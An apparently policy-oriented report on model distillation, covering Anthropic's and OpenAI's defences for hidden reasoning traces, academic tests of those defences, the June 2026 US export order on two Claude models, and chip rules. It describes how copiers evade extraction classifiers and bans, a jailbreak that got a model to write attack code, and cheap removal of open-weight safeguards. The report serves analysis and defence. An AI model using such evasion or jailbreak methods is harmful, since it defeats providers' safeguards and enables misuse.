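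## Anthropic's restrictions on Claude's reasoning

A provider that can't reliably tell copiers from customers can still make its replies less useful to copy. Claude's reasoning traces are the obvious thing to protect, since four of the five companies in Anthropic's September report wanted them. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic announced defences for the traces and said early evidence suggested that distillers were harvesting around 90 to 99 percent less data.

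### Why reasoning is worth more than answers

A language model writes one token at a time, and everything it has written so far helps determine the next token. On a hard problem, its working contains intermediate results that it needs later. A student model trained on the full working learns to produce those results too. If it sees only the question and the answer "42", it learns to answer immediately, which rarely works on such problems. The full working also gives the student far more to learn from, because it can run to thousands of tokens, while the answer alone has one or two.

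A trace contains material that never appears in the answer, such as approaches the model tried and dropped. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026 after somebody targeted the reasoning of OpenAI's own models, gives this as one reason copiers want traces.

Training on traces also prepares a student model well for reinforcement learning, in which the student has to succeed occasionally before it can improve. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) found that distillation increased the number of maths problems a student could solve at least once in many tries. Students trained with distillation and then reinforcement learning did better than students trained with only one of the two.

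Anthropic measured the value of traces on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems for a model to fix in open-source software. 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that a student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent, while one trained on summaries of the traces scored 71.8 percent. The student trained on summaries failed 43 more problems, an increase of about 44 percent.

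The paper gives no score for the student before this training, which makes the gap hard to interpret. If the student started at 70 percent, the summaries provided only about a sixth as much improvement as the full traces, and withholding the traces would prevent most of the copying. If it started at 50 percent, the summaries provided nearly three quarters as much, and a copier could do quite well without the traces. The comparison also doesn't show what a student would learn from Claude's final answers alone.

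### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic was already encrypting Claude's reasoning and showing customers only a summary, but copiers had found ways round these protections.

The first new defence is called preserved thinking. In a long conversation, the customer's software sends Claude's earlier reasoning back with each request so that Claude can continue from where it stopped. This reasoning is in encrypted "thinking blocks" that the customer can't read. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If they differ, the API returns an error or, if the customer prefers, removes the block and lets Claude continue without it.

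The check first applied to API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse among new accounts. That probably made older accounts, and stolen keys to them, more valuable to copiers. On the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 models, the check covers every API account, including those on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. Older accounts remain exempt on models such as Opus 5.5.

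Anthropic also stopped older Claude models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. On several recent models, only the account that produced a thinking block, or an account linked to it, can use that block. A copier that loses an account will therefore find it harder to continue its saved transcripts from another account. If a transfer station moves a customer to a different account mid-conversation, the API drops the earlier reasoning, and the next reply may be slower and use more tokens.

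A two-stage classifier looks for attempts to extract the reasoning. In such systems, the first stage usually screens all traffic using little compute, and a more careful second stage examines whatever the first one flags. Anthropic puts the false-positive rate below 0.1 percent, close to that of the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. Khilar's detectors did not get close to so low a rate, but the classifier has an easier task, because anyone seeking hidden reasoning has to ask for it in some form, while answers alone can be collected with ordinary questions.

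Even a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent could block many legitimate requests. Suppose one request in a thousand is an extraction attempt and the classifier catches them all. In a million requests, it would correctly block 1,000 and wrongly block up to 999, so nearly half of the blocked requests could come from legitimate customers. That share would be much lower if extraction attempts were more common.

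The remaining measures discourage repeated attempts. Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests blocked by any safeguard with a false-positive rate under 0.1 percent. But the charge is small. At the prices in the earlier worked example, a million failed attempts of 1,000 tokens each would cost $8,000 if Anthropic bills only for the prompt, and a copier using a stolen card would pay nothing.

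Account bans probably matter more. 许 reports that Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation. At the peak pace of Alibaba's accounts, an account banned after two hours would collect about 70 replies, so a copier would need about 70 accounts to collect 5,000.

### What fell by 90 to 99 percent

Anthropic's headline figure covers only reasoning. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the company as saying that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" is 10 to 100 times lower than before. Distillers who can't get the reasoning can still save Claude's final answers, its code, the way it uses tools and the grades it gives to another model's work. A count of reasoning tokens therefore can't establish Anthropic's claim, in the short description attached to its announcement,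 that it reduced "the rate of distillation" by more than 90 percent.

Anthropic measured the reduction itself, and it can count only the extraction it recognises. The count would fall if some copiers gave up, but also if they switched to a method that the classifier misses or moved to another company's model. Anthropic also announced the result only six weeks after the cut-off date for preserved thinking, which gave copiers little time to adapt.

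The range is also wide, because a 90 percent reduction leaves ten times as much as a 99 percent one. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges between May and July had fallen by 90 percent, about 15 million would remain, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to all three laboratories in February. A 99 percent reduction would leave 1.5 million, still 300 times the size of the Shanghai Jiao Tong dataset. The defences could therefore stop most bulk copying of reasoning and still leave a copier with enough for a carefully chosen set of examples.

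OpenAI announced similar defences on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. According to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026), OpenAI's API now discards a model's earlier reasoning when a customer changes the messages that came before it, and classifiers look for leaked reasoning in what the model sends to outside tools.

OpenAI tested these defences with simulated attacks instead of counting what real copiers took. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) reports that the average success rate in the company's in-house tests fell from 54.0 percent with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra. This avoids one weakness of Anthropic's figure, since a simulated attacker can't leave for another provider. But a low average can still include a method that works reliably. If one of 500 tested methods always worked and the rest always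 failed, the average would also be 0.2 percent, and a copier that found the working method would use it every time.

### Independent tests of output restrictions

Outside researchers can't run Anthropic's defences on Anthropic's traffic, but they have tested the general idea on smaller models. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, March 2026) compared nine versions of four defences: paraphrasing the teacher model's replies, replacing some with plausible wrong answers, cutting them short, and removing the reasoning so that only the final answer remained. In each case the student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on replies from the teacher, Qwen3-14B, to the same 10,000 maths, programming and general-instruction prompts.

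The table shows the scores with no defence, with the strongest version of each of the first three defences, and with reasoning removed. The last column shows the scores of the teacher's own replies after the defence altered them, which indicates how much the defence harms legitimate users.

| Defence | Student, maths | Student, programming | Teacher, maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78.4% |
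| Heaviest paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 72.2% |
| 30 percent wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 60.0% |
| Replies cut to 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 68.2% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 12.6% |

Removing the reasoning was the only defence that had much effect on the student model, and it worked only on maths. The student ended up worse at maths than before any training. Jiang suggests this is because answers without reasoning taught it to skip the steps. A real copier would notice this and discard the data, so it would lose the money it spent on the data but still have its original model. None of the defences removed the student's programming skill. A program contains much of its own working, so a student can learn from it without seeing the teacher's reasoning.

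The teacher's fall to 12.6 percent accuracy is odd. If the defence deleted the working after the teacher had finished, the final answers should have been as accurate as before. The deletion may also have removed or damaged many of the answers. In that case the student also trained on bad data, and both the protection and the loss of accuracy for users are smaller than the experiment measured.

Hiding Claude's reasoning is a milder measure than the one in Jiang's experiment, because Claude still works through the problem before it answers and can still explain the steps in its answer. Customers therefore lose less, but copiers also lose less. Anthropic's result also suggests that traces matter more for programming than Jiang found. This is probably because SWE-bench Verified requires a model to find and fix faults in large existing projects, while Jiang's programming test consisted of writing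 short, self-contained functions, which the student could mostly do already.

Jiang assumed a copier that sent each prompt once and trained on whatever came back. In June 2026 Libon and colleagues argued that it is meaningless to call a defence effective without stating what the copier can do. They want every evaluation to specify the copier's budgets for API calls and for distinct prompts, as well as the interface, which includes everything a customer can send and the API reveals. For example, some APIs let the customer write the beginning of the model's reply, and some report how probable each token was.

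Their test case was antidistillation sampling, the distortion of replies described earlier. Its inventors had evaluated it against the simple kind of copier that Jiang assumed, and there it looked useful, reducing the student's accuracy by about 40 percent and the teacher's by 20 percent. Libon and colleagues argue that small, realistic changes to those assumptions are enough to reverse that conclusion. They warn that regulators and courts might rely on a defence that had passed only a weak test, which could do more harm than having no defence.

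Anthropic's claim leaves out much of this. Preserved thinking narrows the interface, while bans and usage limits reduce the number of calls a copier can make. None of these measures affects the supply of prompts, which is almost endless for a relay like Moonshot's because its own users provide them. The reduction Anthropic claims is also for distillers as a group, so a well-funded laboratory may have lost much less than the average.

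Javaheri and colleagues identify another gap in the research. Most studies test the student immediately after distillation, although a serious laboratory would usually continue with reinforcement learning. They trained 3-billion-parameter students on either a teacher's full reasoning or material derived from summaries of it. The student trained on the full reasoning did better at first, but after reinforcement learning the two performed essentially the same on the harder maths tests, and both beat a student that had skipped distillation. The result was similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers. Antidistillation sampling also stopped working after reinforcement learning, unless it was strong enough to ruin the teacher's own answers.

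If this holds for large models, Anthropic's 8.6-point gap could shrink or disappear once the copier trained its student further. But O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's results, after fine-tuning and light reinforcement learning, students given exact traces of programming and defensive security work still did better than those given summaries. Both findings may be right, because Javaheri and colleagues tested only maths and small models, and more reinforcement learning might have closed OpenAI's gap too. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its defence is worthwhile, whereas the Oxford-led team had no obvious reason to favour either result.

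This disagreement also matters for the chip controls, because reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing power. If a copier has to do extra reinforcement learning to make up for missing traces, hiding the traces makes it more dependent on chips, and the two restrictions reinforce each other. But Javaheri and colleagues expect capable copiers to do this training anyway, in which case hiding the traces adds only the modest work of processing the summaries.

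### Copiers that move to another model

Javaheri and colleagues think restricting one dangerous subject is more promising than trying to make replies in general hard to learn from. They cite Fable's cybersecurity safeguards as an example, but Zhipu got around those by using a rival's model, with the older Claude Opus 4.6 as grader.

Anthropic could extend the newer safeguards to Opus 4.6, an older model, or withdraw it, though either would affect customers who still depend on it. 许 names Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1 among the models that the extraction classifier covers, but does not mention Opus 4.6. The barriers between models would not have stopped Zhipu's grading either, because Opus 4.6 was given another company's answers rather than Fable's hidden reasoning.

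Anthropic can't stop a copier from using a rival's model. When one provider defends alone, the copier loses only the difference between that provider's model and the best one it can still copy. Suppose three companies' models score 80, 78 and 70 on the skill a copier wants. If only the first company defends its model, the copier falls back to 78. If the second does too, the copier falls back to 70. The first company's defence therefore lowers the best score available to the copier by 2 points on its own, but by 10 once the second company also defends.

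To some extent this has happened. OpenAI's November measures closely resemble Anthropic's. Google had already stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Google had also blocked one known way of extracting the reasoning by the time Javaheri and colleagues ran their experiments. But whatever American providers restrict, a copier can still use models whose weights are public, many of which show their reasoning in full.

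### Why a provider might not bother

Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. At the Fable 5.2 prices used earlier, each trillion tokens would bring in between $8 million, if all were input, and $40 million, if all were output. Cheaper models would bring in less. Anthropic also says that the resellers behind these campaigns often use stolen cards, so it would not have collected some of that revenue. A provider that answers fraudulent requests pays for the computing and may get nothing in return, so it has a reason to block them whether or not they come from distillers.

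When a copier pays for access, the provider that serves it keeps all the revenue, but the cheaper competitor that results hurts every provider. For example, a copier might offer $10 million to any one of five equal companies, and the copied model might later cost the five $30 million in lost sales, divided equally. The company that accepts gains $10 million and loses $6 million, so it ends up $4 million ahead, but the five together lose $20 million. A company that refuses will probably lose its $6 million anyway, because the copier can go to one of the others.

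If most of the lost sales would be its own, a market leader has a good reason to defend its model even when nobody else does. This may be why Anthropic and OpenAI acted while still competing for customers. A company with a slightly weaker model and a smaller market share has less to lose and may welcome the business that the leaders turn away.

Strict defences can also drive away legitimate customers, some of whom had to change their software to work with preserved thinking. Javaheri and colleagues expect users to choose a more convenient model over a better defended one, which limits how much any company can withhold from its replies. Chip exporters face less of this problem because American licensing rules bind both Nvidia and its American competitors. Anthropic can only urge other developers, cloud platforms and companies that run models for others to adopt similar defences, as it did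 in October.

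## The June 2026 order that applied export controls to Claude

Anthropic and OpenAI protect their models' reasoning voluntarily, and a rival that doesn't faces no penalty. A government can make such protection mandatory. The closest the United States has come is a letter the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic on 12 June 2026, which forbade it to let foreign nationals use two Claude models without an export licence. The order covered one company and lasted 18 days, but it was the first practical test of an export control on access to a running model.

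### How the order worked

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days earlier. They are versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is meant for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners that look for and fix software security flaws.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the company had 90 minutes to comply. Bloomberg reported that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, News Times, 2026).

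In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said that another company had claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, meaning it had got round the model's safeguards. The administration had reportedly asked Anthropic, unsuccessfully, to hold back its latest models, and wanted them locked down until the government had strengthened its own security.

The other company was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. In Anthropic's own tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could also write the attack code. Anthropic wanted its models back on sale, but the government had Amazon's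 report and could check these results.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that the order was based on a risk evaluation, not a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both Fable's original safeguards and the improved ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

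Fear that the models would be copied may have contributed to the order. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials were also worried about distillation and Chinese access to the models. Anthropic says nobody raised these concerns with the company.

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, including those working in the United States. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that cutting them off could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

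Anthropic complied by switching off both models for everybody, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address gives only a rough location, which a user can disguise, and a Canadian living in Seattle has an American address. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that customers did not have to prove their nationality when they signed up. A driving licence wouldn't have proved it either, because most American licences don't show citizenship.

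The penalties also gave Anthropic a strong reason to be cautious. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A nationality check that misjudged one person in a thousand would misjudge 100,000 of every 100 million users, and each foreigner it let through could have been a violation. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect customers' citizenship and nationality. That might help it comply with a similar order more selectively.

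On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let listed "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter did not exempt Fable 5. Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks" they now presented, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

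By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also flags harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards for testing, prompt reports of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. None of these published commitments required Anthropic to identify its customers.

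### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, cover information as well as goods. Emailing controlled technical drawings abroad is an export. Showing them to a foreign national inside the United States can also be a "deemed export" to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if a company shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in Seattle, the regulations treat that as an export to Canada.

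BIS usually makes its rules in public, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which privately tells the company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before publishing a broader rule. The letters take effect without public comment, and Kessler told Congress that, unlike licence decisions, they don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

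American companies had long understood that remote use of their software was not an export. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that a customer who runs a program on a cloud company's computers, without receiving the program's source code or underlying technology, has not been sent anything. Mayer Brown found all three opinions still on the BIS website after the June order. In January 2026, the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had that authority.

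The January 2025 rule on model weights didn't apply either, because it covered only copies of the weights. Chris McGuire noted on ChinaTalk that the administration was declining to enforce its predecessor's controls on models while introducing new ones.

BIS has controlled exports of some software, such as encryption tools, for decades, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The June order was new in treating access to a running model as the export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the regulations allow this. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not count, because it reveals nothing. A Fable user sees the model's answers but not its weights, source code or design.

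The government could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release, because enough answers reveal what the model can do. The essay compares distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into "object code" that it can run. The regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports, even though an expert can, with difficulty, work backwards from it to something like the source. By the same reasoning, distillation probably doesn't turn access to a model into a release. The case for calling distillation a release is arguably even weaker than the case for reverse engineering, since the copier ends up with a different model that imitates the original.

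Rozenshtein raises another possibility, that an answer containing working attack code might count as "technology", which the regulations define as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. That could justify a control on certain answers, but it would be a poor basis for an order covering every answer, including help with French grammar, unless the safeguards were so weak that blocking all access was the only way to stop the dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards were that weak. The regulations' definition of technology also includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording back to at least 1996, long before Claude existed.

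The order also applied equally to Britons and Canadians, although one of its two legal bases was a section on military-intelligence users in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela. The other basis allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice procedure for using that power. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether other companies' models had the same capabilities.

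Legion, a legal-technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide. A provider that received a similar letter now would still not know whether the department had that authority, and would face the same penalties if it guessed wrong.

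### Whom such an order can't reach

While the order was in force, no transfer station could sell access to Fable 5, because Anthropic wasn't running it for any customers. No other restriction on Claude has been as hard to evade. But Anthropic's other models stayed available, and copiers mostly used those before and after the order.

An order that covered more models but exempted American users would disrupt businesses less, but copiers could evade it much more easily. One weakness is the definition of a foreign person, which, according to the Harvard Law Review essay, covers organisations not incorporated in the United States. A Chinese laboratory's Delaware subsidiary could therefore count as American, although its foreign employees would not. If the subsidiary sent Claude's answers to its parent, that might itself be an export, but Anthropic wouldn't see it. Anthropic's own ban is stricter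 here because it depends on who owns a company.

Cloud platforms run Claude in data centres around the world. American technology generally stays under BIS's rules after it leaves the country, and the June letter covered re-exports and transfers within other countries. On paper, so, it applied to a German company using a copy of Claude in a Frankfurt data centre, but in practice the cloud company would have to do the checking. Customers may not know that they are using a controlled model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Bombach advises companies to look for it in embedded tools and software agents, and at their affiliates, as well as in direct API calls.

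BIS can forbid a reseller in Singapore from passing Claude's answers to China, but it has to find the reseller first and may need the local government's help to punish it. Some transfer stations already use stolen cards and break Chinese registration rules, so another prohibition might do little to deter them. The R Street Institute points out that an American customer can also forward the answers.

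A foreign developer that runs its own model in its own country exports nothing from the United States. The US government can restrict the chips the developer uses, as the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres does, but it has no comparable control over the developer's API.

Restricting access to models with public weights is even harder, because their users have no accounts to close. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes how the British and American governments' testing institutes assessed one of these models, Moonshot's Kimi K3, in July. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models completed it six or seven times.

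K3 was therefore clearly weaker than the best closed models, but the gap soon narrowed. According to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, an American developer found in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks on its own about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release. The committees say that removing such a model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

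### Speed, legal force and a common rule

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless presents the case for the June letter as an argument from caution. If a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous capabilities, officials should stop access first and settle the technical dispute afterwards. This argument is persuasive for a model that could help somebody attack a power grid within days. It applies less well to distillation, where the harm builds up over months and a provider can act against one group of accounts at a time.

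Legal force matters more for distillation. A company that breaks Anthropic's terms risks losing an account, while breaking an export control can be a crime. A criminal investigation could also lead to searches and extradition requests, which a private company can't make. A laboratory's staff in Beijing have much less reason to worry about these than people and companies with something to lose in the United States or an allied country, such as cloud platforms and the owners of shell companies.

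A common rule would also stop a provider from gaining customers by being laxer than its rivals. The June order didn't prevent this. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, although in Anthropic's tests it could find the same vulnerabilities. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to control comparable models.

The threat of an order may have influenced other companies, though. The government asked OpenAI for a limited release of GPT-5.6, and on 26 June OpenAI released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Kessler later told Congress that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary review process set up in a June executive order. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) describes the restrictions as a step towards objective standards for the whole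 industry.

BIS could also write a general rule. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS use a temporary category in the control list to publish the technical features that make a model a concern. Every developer would then know in advance whether its model needed a licence. BIS would still have to establish that using a model through an API is an export, or wait for Congress to say so.

### Objections from critics and allies

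The order fit poorly with the administration's own policy. In the executive order ten days earlier, the administration had promised a voluntary process and ruled out mandatory licensing. It had also been urging other countries to build on American AI, an effort that Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, thinks will now be harder. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the approach volatile and says it undercuts safety and governance worldwide.

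Some critics objected that the order mainly hurt the people it was supposed to protect. Keeping Pace News' *Lessons Being Learned with Fable* reported that security experts had written in an open letter that the order weakened American defenders without seriously constraining their adversaries, since other models had similar capabilities. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing access also hurt allies' cyber defences.

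CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, argues that such controls help China, because a European company that can lose access to an American model in an afternoon has a reason to build on a Chinese model whose weights it can download and keep. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) goes further and argues that export controls can't stop the spread of frontier AI.

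The incentive that CEPA describes is real, but 18 days is too short a time to show how many customers would act on it. Chinese models were also spreading for other reasons. After requesting documents from three American companies, the House committees concluded that cost, ease of customisation and performance close to that of the leading models were driving adoption in the United States, where customers had less reason to fear an export ban. Frequent orders would probably have a larger effect than this single one did.

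The main lesson for allied governments was that an alliance with Washington had not protected their access. *Sovereign by necessity?*, by Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, points out that businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost the models without warning and had no contractual remedy. Few of those countries could build a replacement. The cost of a leading model rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run such systems.

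Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control, pool resources with their neighbours and keep open-weight models in reserve. They warn that this reserve is also vulnerable to political decisions. The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Either the US or the Chinese government can block the release of new versions, although it cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded.

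Washington might instead let allies have a weaker version of the model. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) describes the June order as a step towards giving different countries different versions of the same model, much as Nvidia once sold slower chips in China. This would limit what someone copying the model from abroad could learn through an account in their own region. It would also make accounts in countries with the stronger version more valuable to resellers, who already specialise in supplying access across borders.

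### What Washington has done about distillation

The official reason for the June order was a jailbreak, and the government has dealt with distillation separately. It has described distillation in increasingly strong terms but has imposed few penalties on the companies it accuses. The table shows the main measures.

| Measure in 2026 | What it does or would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum, 23 April | Shares information with AI companies, develops best practices, explores ways to hold copiers accountable | Issued; contains no penalties |
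| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Identifies copiers publicly, considers them for the Entity List, permits sanctions | Approved by a House committee on 22 April |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology | Passed the House in January; still pending at the end of June |
| Bipartisan bill reported in October | Has the standards agency NIST write guidance on distillation | Proposed |

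The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act is the most ambitious of these on distillation. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that it would give the executive branch 180 days to determine which organisations had copied American models and who had supplied them with fraudulent accounts. The executive branch would then publish a list and update it annually for three years. Officials would vote on whether to add the listed organisations and certain majority-owned affiliates to the Entity List. The president could also freeze their property under the emergency powers behind most American sanctions.

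The article supports sanctions and argues that this discretion is useful because Washington could offer to withhold sanctions if a laboratory stopped copying. The mandatory investigation might be just as valuable because it would have to assess how much distillation contributes to each laboratory's models, which company disclosures have not settled. IAPS wants policy to go further by tying distillation to advanced chip access, with specific ways to hold copiers accountable.

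In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass the bill. The October proposal, reported in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), is much milder because guidance is not binding.

Prosecutors may already be able to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that breaking a provider's terms doesn't normally violate this law, but that using false accounts or proxies to regain access after a ban might. That would fit the evidence well, because Anthropic has documented bans followed by new accounts, while nobody has shown publicly how much of any Chinese model came from Claude.

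Sokhansanj also thinks that distillation is very unlikely to count as theft of trade secrets, because any customer can see a model's ordinary answers. He made an exception for full reasoning that the provider keeps hidden, but wrote in July that there was no evidence of copiers getting it. Anthropic later said that copiers were extracting this hidden reasoning. If it can prove this in court, its claim would be considerably stronger under Sokhansanj's test.

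*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that BIS had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation by mid-October. Hansen was still calling for such listings a month later. When Kessler testified in July, BIS had added no one to the list since October 2025, its longest gap since 2008. Zhipu is on the list, but its listing appears to predate the 2026 disclosures.

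Zhipu used Claude in June and July despite being on the Entity List, which suggests that listing the other laboratories would do little by itself to keep them off American APIs. The Entity List restricts only exports, so it does not cover API access unless answering a prompt counts as an export. Even if it does, the provider would have to recognise a customer using a false name. A listing would do more to restrict a laboratory's purchases of chips and other American technology, and it would oblige cloud companies and API resellers to screen their customers more carefully.

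## Whether lost access slowed Chinese developers in late 2026

On 26 November 2026 Reuters reported that American restrictions were slowing Zhipu and Moonshot, two of the laboratories that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but was behind schedule, according to the report, which The Business Times carried as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One source attributed part of the delay to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing.

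This is the most direct evidence so far that restricting an API can slow a foreign developer. But the US government tightened its chip rules in the same month, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two restrictions.

### The rule on overseas data centres

In early November, American law still did not stop cloud companies from selling computing power to Chinese customers, as Hess noted in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (2026). Chinese laboratories took advantage of this. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Moonshot's Kimi K3.

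The Commerce Department's rule of 19 November does not ban such rentals but requires a licence to supply chips to data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. KIberblick puts that threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s.

The rule covers some obvious workarounds. Morrison Foerster explain that it adds together "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share resources and balance work as a single system. It also applies to a data centre that starts serving Chinese companies after its chips have arrived. Data centres that were already serving them above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS is taking comments until 19 January and could still change the details.

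Training one model at several sites requires them to exchange data constantly, so the rule would probably treat them as linked and count them as one site. Running a finished model is easier to divide up, since each site can answer its own users without the others. The rule should therefore hinder training more than it hinders serving customers.

Moonshot has a lot to lose, because it trains its models on computing power that it rents abroad. *Moonshot AI sucht laut CNBC Blackwell-Rechenleistung in Europa* (Dobler, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the company wanted at least 8,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) in Europe. That is about 24 times the threshold. On the assumptions used earlier, that many chips would shorten a training run of 10²⁶ operations from nearly 14 years to about seven months. Moonshot mainly wanted capacity to run finished models, though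 it also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

Zhipu is less exposed. It has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

### What the timing shows

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August 2026 | Anthropic's new protection for Claude's reasoning starts to cover newly created API accounts |
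| 12 October | Anthropic announces that distillers are extracting 90 to 99 percent less reasoning |
| 17 October and the following week | DeepSeek and Moonshot release upgraded models |
| 19 November | The rule on overseas data centres takes effect |
| 20 November | OpenAI announces similar protection for its models' reasoning |
| 23 November | Zhipu releases GLM-5.4 |
| 26 November | Reuters reports that GLM-5.5 is late |
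| 17 February 2027 | Deadline for existing data centres to get a licence |

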